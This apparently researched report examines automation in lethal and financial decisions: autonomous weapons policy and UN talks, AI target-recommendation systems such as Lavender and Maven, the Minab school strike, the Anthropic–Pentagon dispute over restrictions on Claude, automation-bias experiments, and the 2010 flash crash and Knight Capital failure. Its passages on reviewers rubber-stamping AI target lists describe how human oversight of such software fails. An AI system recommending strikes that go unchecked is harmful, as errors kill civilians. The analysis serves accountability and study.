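Letting the computer decide would have saved the airliner only under some rules. A rule that required a descending target would have spared it, but one that allowed the ship to fire at any aircraft that flew towards it and ignored its warnings would have destroyed the airliner sooner. The case is better evidence for a smaller change, an alarm that goes off when someone reports a descent while the radar records a climb. Rogers would still have made the decision, but he would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

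In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, having mistaken it for an enemy missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### Drones that guide themselves

Defensive systems stay close to what they protect and fire at objects coming towards it. An attacking drone searches for its target, often in places where there are also civilians, which makes it much harder to set safe conditions in advance.

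Terminal guidance is easy to confuse with autonomous search. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on a video screen, and the drone's software steers it to that target over the last few hundred metres. With autonomous search, a person chooses an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks whatever it finds that matches, so the person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

Weapons that search for their own targets predate the current enthusiasm for AI. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at radars when it detects their signals, and sold it abroad in the 1990s. Detecting those signals doesn't require machine learning. Tanks and soldiers don't emit them, so software that searches for tanks or soldiers has to recognise them in images.

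In Ukraine, jamming has made terminal guidance very attractive. A jammer near the target can cut the radio link just as the drone approaches, and the software lets the drone finish the attack. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. It very plausibly helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain because she relied heavily on interviews with people in the Ukrainian armed forces and industry, who want the technology to succeed. She also found that full autonomy was still an aim, not normal practice.

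The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is much weaker. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denied that the drone worked that way. The panel did not establish that one had selected and killed anybody, although many news stories reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

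In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. The agency had examined captured drones and found a powerful American-designed computer module inside. The module is decent evidence that the drone can process video on board, but it doesn't show whether an operator approved the target in any particular attack. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless.

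Manufacturers' announcements are weaker evidence. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The announcement covers the order, but not how many kits reached the front, how often they hit their targets, or what they hit by mistake. Companies rarely publish information about mistaken hits.

By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few cases but were not widespread, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The activists had reason to claim more, which makes their estimate more credible. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

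### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though many people read it that way.

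Under the directive, a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The person must also judge that the use complies with the laws of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander who sends a drone to search a stretch of desert for tanks could meet these requirements without seeing the tanks.

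The directive bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, said so when he presented it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Some insiders have nevertheless misdescribed the policy. CSIS quotes an Army colonel who worked on defence against drones and said in 2021 that the policy did not allow a human out of the loop, and comments that he is "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official made the same error in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news site NOTUS, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is incorrect because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode can fire without a further human order.

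The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects, such as Phalanx, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, summarised the other safeguards in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth: the weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographical area, let people end their use and withstand enemy interference.

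These requirements are useful, and the limit on area would protect civilians more than a hurried approval would. But outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to name any weapon that had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed a serious effort at policy but considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical dangers.

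The rules may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest published version. Gallego worries that a quick revision could shorten testing or reduce the room for human judgement.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished guidance on choosing targets, which Bloomberg News later obtained. The revised guidance envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon replied that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which can be true only if the automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis don't count as AI.

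The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the start date (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. One operator can't pilot hundreds of drones at once, so large numbers will push the military towards letting the drones do more by themselves.

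### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They disagree about whether existing law is enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance to certain places and times. Such a treaty could still allow a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position.

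Russia and the United States say that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and both oppose new binding rules. The United States has also argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. That argument could be right for a drone that follows a vehicle a person has chosen, but it is much less convincing for a drone that has to find a legitimate target by itself, because accuracy doesn't help if the software has picked the wrong vehicle.

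In a 2022 paper, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined the term narrowly. A weapon must meet several conditions to count as unacceptable, including that nobody can stop it once it is running. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument in 2026 without settling whether it would be binding. American and Russian diplomats had weakened the draft in September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person check certain AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post's report relies on documents and three unnamed people, but the changes fit both countries' public positions.

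The following month, 163 states supported a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. A majority was not enough at the convention's review conference in Geneva, because any party to the convention can block a decision. The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed beginning negotiations on a treaty. Russian objections about procedure forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the proposal failed. Ukraine, which needs these weapons more than almost any other country, was among those that supported or would have accepted binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

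The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and it has the better case because the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

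Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s, when the convention's members could not agree on a ban. Both treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either.

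## Software that recommends targets for people to approve

Armies also use software that recommends what to attack but cannot fire anything itself, and a person has to approve the attack. This is decision support with a human in the loop, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it, even though the software in practice chooses the target if the person approves whatever it recommends.

### From data to strike

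The process usually has five steps:

1. Data in. The software collects satellite images, drone video, phone records, intercepted messages and entries from older intelligence databases.
2. Score or match. It compares each object or person with examples it has learned from, and estimates how likely it is that this is a missile launcher, say, or a militant.
3. Ranked list. It puts the likeliest or most valuable targets at the top and drops those below a threshold.
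4. Human review. Analysts, lawyers and commanders check the recommendation and approve or reject it.
5. Strike. Someone assigns a weapon, and a crew launches it.

People choose the threshold in the third step. An army that wants more targets can lower it and get them without learning anything new about anyone. The fourth step is much easier for some recommendations than for others. An analyst can look at a photograph and see whether it shows a tank. But if the software gives a man a high score because of his phone habits, the analyst has to review the intelligence behind the score, which could take hours.

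### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The main source on the Israeli system Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and looked for people with similar traits, such as often changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

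In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. This figure counts the people listed, not the people attacked. Officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10 percent were wrong. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one officer said that people were often only a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target. He used the time mainly to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

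If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in 206 hours, or about 26 working days. Checking that each target was male would have caught the women listed by mistake, but not a policeman whose calls resembled a militant's or a man who had bought a militant's old phone.

Lavender's reviewers were usually in no immediate danger, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Many of the targets were at home with their families, and a second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when one of them arrived home. But commanders pressed the reviewers for more targets. One officer said that on days with too few, they attacked people with lower ratings. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in those weeks, so a wrong approval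 could kill a whole family.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings rather than people. An earlier +972 report, as summarised by The Conversation, said the system generated targets "almost automatically". The Israeli army said on its website in 2023 that Gospel uses AI to produce recommendations for an analyst, and that the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said it produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 per year before then.

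Israel disputes most of what the officers said about Lavender. In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called such systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The army said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

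The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the colonel who led the AI centre of the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that takes a list of known dangerous people and finds others like them. The army had used it in 2021 to look for Hamas commanders. He also said that people made the decisions.

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for its own investigation, published in December 2024. It reported that the army had quickly run through its list of vetted targets and then used an unproven AI system to find new ones on a vast scale. It also found an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports the general account, but the 37,000 names, the 10 percent error rate and the 20 seconds still come from +972's anonymous officers. The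 army has not published its own figures, and practice may well have differed between units and changed after the first weeks. The written rule that analysts must examine each target is compatible with the reported 20-second checks, because analysts may not always have followed it.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven now combines more than 150 sources of data and lets officers plan operations in one program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

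Bloomberg reported in 2024 that, in an early comparison, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but it was attractive more for its speed than its accuracy, because it can search far more images than any staff could.

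The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Maven software cut much of this work to several minutes.

The campaign also used commercial language models. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as drawing on models such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that Claude and Maven had become integral to targeting support in Iran and Venezuela, according to International Business Times UK's *US at Fault for Bombing Iran School*. A language model can summarise thousands of reports and answer an officer's questions about them, but little is public about what officers asked or how they checked the answers. The military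 said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials put the death toll between 168 and 180. The American government had not confirmed any number when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* in March.

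A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data, which two people who knew about the inquiry confirmed to The Washington Post (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when officers loaded it into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day.

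The Pentagon has not released its full report, so what is known about it comes from unnamed officials. Officials directly involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI was among the causes. Some officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

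In March, Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile, because some officers seem to have relied on warnings that never came, while others ignored the warnings they received. Both could be true if the officers were using different programs, or if the warnings gave only the age of the data, since a program can easily report that an entry is ten years old without detecting that the building is now a school.

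So the investigators apparently found that software contributed, through the speed it made possible and the trust people placed in it. Nothing public shows that Maven malfunctioned or selected the school against the evidence it had, or that Claude had any part in choosing it. The original error was a database entry that people had failed to update. I give the investigators' account more weight than Semafor's because they had seen more of the evidence, though military officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor.

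Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. The officials were not sure a review would have caught the mistake, but such reviews include mapping the civilians around a target, and the school operated openly.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target and that its failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

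### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The day before the campaign began, the American government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute, which was over two kinds of use.

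Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

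The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. This is a reasonable concern for a military that might discover in the middle of a war that its software will not perform a task. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He also threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of defence work, or to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

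On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results, partly because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The judge found that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the military had installed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the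 product, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In practice the Pentagon has won so far. It planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, and it may bar its contractors from using them in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

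The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was not about software that recommends targets. Anthropic objected to removing people from the decision entirely, and Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses it supported. If the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, officers could still have used Claude to help prepare the strikes on Iran, as long as a person approved each one. The restriction was also only a promise in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the military used the model.

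### How often people catch the software's mistakes

Experiments can test how well people catch a system's mistakes by giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest such experiment on a military subject. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to identify aircraft in pictures. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the source of the suggestion had been tested.

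People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more experience and levelled off among people who knew AI well. Participants also relied more on an adviser that the researchers had described as highly competent, and the difficulty of the task also affected their choices. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse before further training makes them better. However, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

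Holbrook and co-workers (2024) tried to make the stakes feel more real in two experiments with more than 500 participants. They briefly showed participants a series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then showed one again without its mark and asked whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its own answer, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

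Professionals also accept wrong suggestions from computers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

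In other studies, people trusted algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even if it still performs better than they do. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that when making forecasts, professionals in American national security relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Agarwal and co-workers (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. In a Dutch experiment with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

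Evidence on serving officers is more limited. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed colleagues at American war colleges and found that they supported adopting AI weapons despite having little trust in them. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who says they distrust software may still approve its suggestions when tired.

Whether people trust a system too much or too little seems to depend on whether they have seen it fail, how hard the task is and how much they know. Unlike a forecaster, who soon learns whether a forecast was right, a person who approves a strike may never learn that the man it killed was not a militant, so she gets few chances to lose confidence in the software.

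The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let $N$ be the number of recommendations a day, $e$ the share that are wrong, and $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The number of wrong approvals a day is

$$W = N \times e \times (1-c).$$

Suppose the software recommends 100 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 20 percent of the errors approve 8 wrong targets a day, while reviewers who catch 80 percent approve 2.

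| Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals from 100 recommendations | Wrong approvals from 1,000 recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8 | 80 |
| 80% | 2 | 20 |

The inexperienced radiologists caught about 20 percent of the errors, and the experts caught 46 percent. Finding a tumour is a different task from finding a militant, but people reviewing targets who caught errors at the experts' rate would let through five or six a day.

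The last column shows why producing recommendations faster is dangerous even if the software stays just as accurate. Careful reviewers of 1,000 recommendations a day approve 20 wrong targets, more than careless reviewers of 100 do. The reviewers would probably also become less careful, because they would have less time for each recommendation. At half an hour each, 100 reviews take 50 hours, or about six people working full days. A thousand would take more than sixty people, and an army that uses the software to save staff is unlikely to hire that many.

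### When a review counts as a decision

A signature shows that a person authorised a strike. It doesn't show that she could have caught a mistake. For that, a review needs at least the following:

- The reviewer sees the evidence behind the recommendation, including its date, and not only a score. Lavender's reviewers did not have to look at the raw intelligence.
- She checks at least one source that the software did not use. In Minab, comparing an old satellite photograph with a recent one would have shown the new walls.
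- She has as much time as the case needs, even if the day's list stays short.
- She knows what kinds of mistake the software makes and which of them it cannot detect. Some officers at Central Command expected Maven to find outdated entries without any clear reason to think it would.
- She can refuse without having to justify herself more than she would for approving, and nothing happens until she approves.

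An army could meet all five conditions on paper while its reviewers approve every recommendation, so it should also count refusals. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers refuse only 1, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A high refusal rate is less informative, because the reviewers may be refusing correct recommendations. A better test is to slip a few recommendations known to be wrong into the daily list, with a safeguard so that none can lead to a strike, and count how many the reviewers approve. Airport security services test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

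## Stock markets: the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Stock exchanges don't require a person to approve each trade, whereas armies say that a person approves each target. A large share of orders reach the market without individual approval. People decide in advance what to buy or sell and which program to use, and the program then sets the timing, size and often the price of each order.

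### From an investor's decision to a trade

Suppose a pension fund decides to sell a million shares in one company. A single order of that size would push the price down, so the fund's trader uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them out over minutes or hours. The trader picks the program and sets its limits, such as a minimum price or a deadline. Another program, called a router, then sends each small order to the exchange with the best price.

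At the exchange, a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. It keeps a list of waiting orders, called the order book, and usually fills the best-priced orders first, taking the earliest first when prices are equal. The engine alone determines who trades with whom, but its rule leaves no room for judgement.

The buyer at the other end is often a high-frequency trader, a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Its staff write the strategies and set limits on losses. They can switch a program off, but they can't approve each trade, because a rival would take it before they had read it.

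Computers match buyers with sellers in nearly all trades. High-frequency traders account for a smaller share, and sound recent figures are scarce. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records of every trade in one American futures market in May 2010 and found that about 15 high-frequency accounts made up 34 percent of the volume. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock trading, wrote in 2010 that estimates of the high-frequency share of that trading were typically half or more. Both figures leave out slower programs such as the pension fund's, so the automated share of trading was higher.

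### 6 May 2010: a program with no price limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1,000 points, most of it within five minutes, and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

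The regulators' account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund group Waddell & Reed, which the regulators did not name, began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm instructed only to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

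A rule like this is meant to keep a seller from being noticed. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If they exchange 100,000, it sells 9,000. But high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers, because traders may be reselling the same contracts to each other.

On 6 May, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but they don't like to hold large positions, so they soon began selling them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Each resale counted as volume, and the program was designed to sell faster when volume rose.

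A small model shows when this gets out of hand. Let $s_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, $B$ the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and $k$ the number of trades that follow from each contract it sells, counting the first sale. Then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + k s_t).$$

The selling settles at a steady rate if $k$ is below about 11 and keeps growing if $k$ is higher. With $B$ at 10,000 and $k$ at 5, it levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With $k$ at 12, the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute and 13,000 in the tenth. A lowest acceptable price would have broken this loop, because the program would have stopped selling once the price fell below it.

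The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of what it had held that morning. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it was programmed to do whenever a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price down more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading then resumed with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price began to rise.

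This pause is an independent stop, a separate mechanism that can halt a system even if that system is malfunctioning. Nobody had to notice the crash or telephone Waddell & Reed for the pause to begin. The steepest part of the fall lasted about three and a half minutes, so a person who needed four minutes to understand it would have been too late to stop it.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered, partly because of other safety measures. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop automatically after a sharp move so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed the buyers all at once. The remaining sell orders were matched with offers to buy that nobody had expected to be used, including placeholders at a cent a share. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at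 $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### The dispute over the cause

Brokers objected early on that the fund's order was too small to blame. Investment Magazine (2010) reported a calculation by the broker Instinet that 9 percent meant only 12,600 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., when high-frequency traders exchanged 140,000. That figure understates the order, because the program aimed for 9 percent of everyone's trading, and high-frequency traders made up only about 29 percent of the day's volume. If they had the same share in those three minutes, total volume was around 490,000 contracts, and 9 percent of that would be about 44,000.

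But the program sold only 35,000 in 13 minutes, so it must have fallen well behind its target. The feedback between volume and selling was therefore weaker than the rule implies. Instinet did agree that an algorithm that follows volume alone, with no control on price, is dangerous.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fund's order still overwhelmed the traders who normally absorb such sales. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 1,500. The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern as on the three previous days, which is good evidence that they did not suddenly change strategy when the market fell. They may still have done harm, because that pattern included selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices were falling fastest.

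In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal because it makes other traders think that many people want to sell. His orders on the day of the crash came to about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, according to Fortune (2016), and he changed them thousands of times. The CFTC announced that he had admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. He helped the government catch other cheats and was sentenced to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

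Sarao admitted to manipulation, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They studied the full order book, millisecond by millisecond. His orders were at prices far from the current one, and they found almost no relationship between such distant orders and later price movements. They agree with the regulators' original explanation, that the crash was caused by a very large sale when traders were already nervous. They concede that some algorithms may have used distant orders as signals, which nobody can rule out because the firms' programs are secret.

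Menkveld and Yueshen propose another cause in *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which keeps prices in line and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this activity broke down just before the crash, leaving the fund to depend on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

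The five-second pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund reached the public record later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell which prices were old. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the pause could have been necessary but not sufficient.

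Most of these explanations are compatible. The fund's order is the most likely trigger, but it needed a falling market, cautious intermediaries and separate exchanges to have the effect it did. An essay in Nautilus compares modern markets with a nuclear power plant, because both are complicated and a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. If the comparison is right, removing one trigger makes a crash less likely but still possible. The 1,000-point fall came from separate rules that people had chosen without working out their combined effect, and no person or program chose the fall itself.

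### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Knight Capital failure was much simpler than the flash crash, because one firm's software caused it and the firm's staff were watching. Knight, a broker, handled about 10 percent of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

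Knight's router received large "parent" orders and broke them into small "child" orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted the filled shares and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the update to one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and the firm had no rule requiring it.

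The scheme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees didn't usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

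Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By mistake, Knight had ended up with $3.5 billion of shares and had sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

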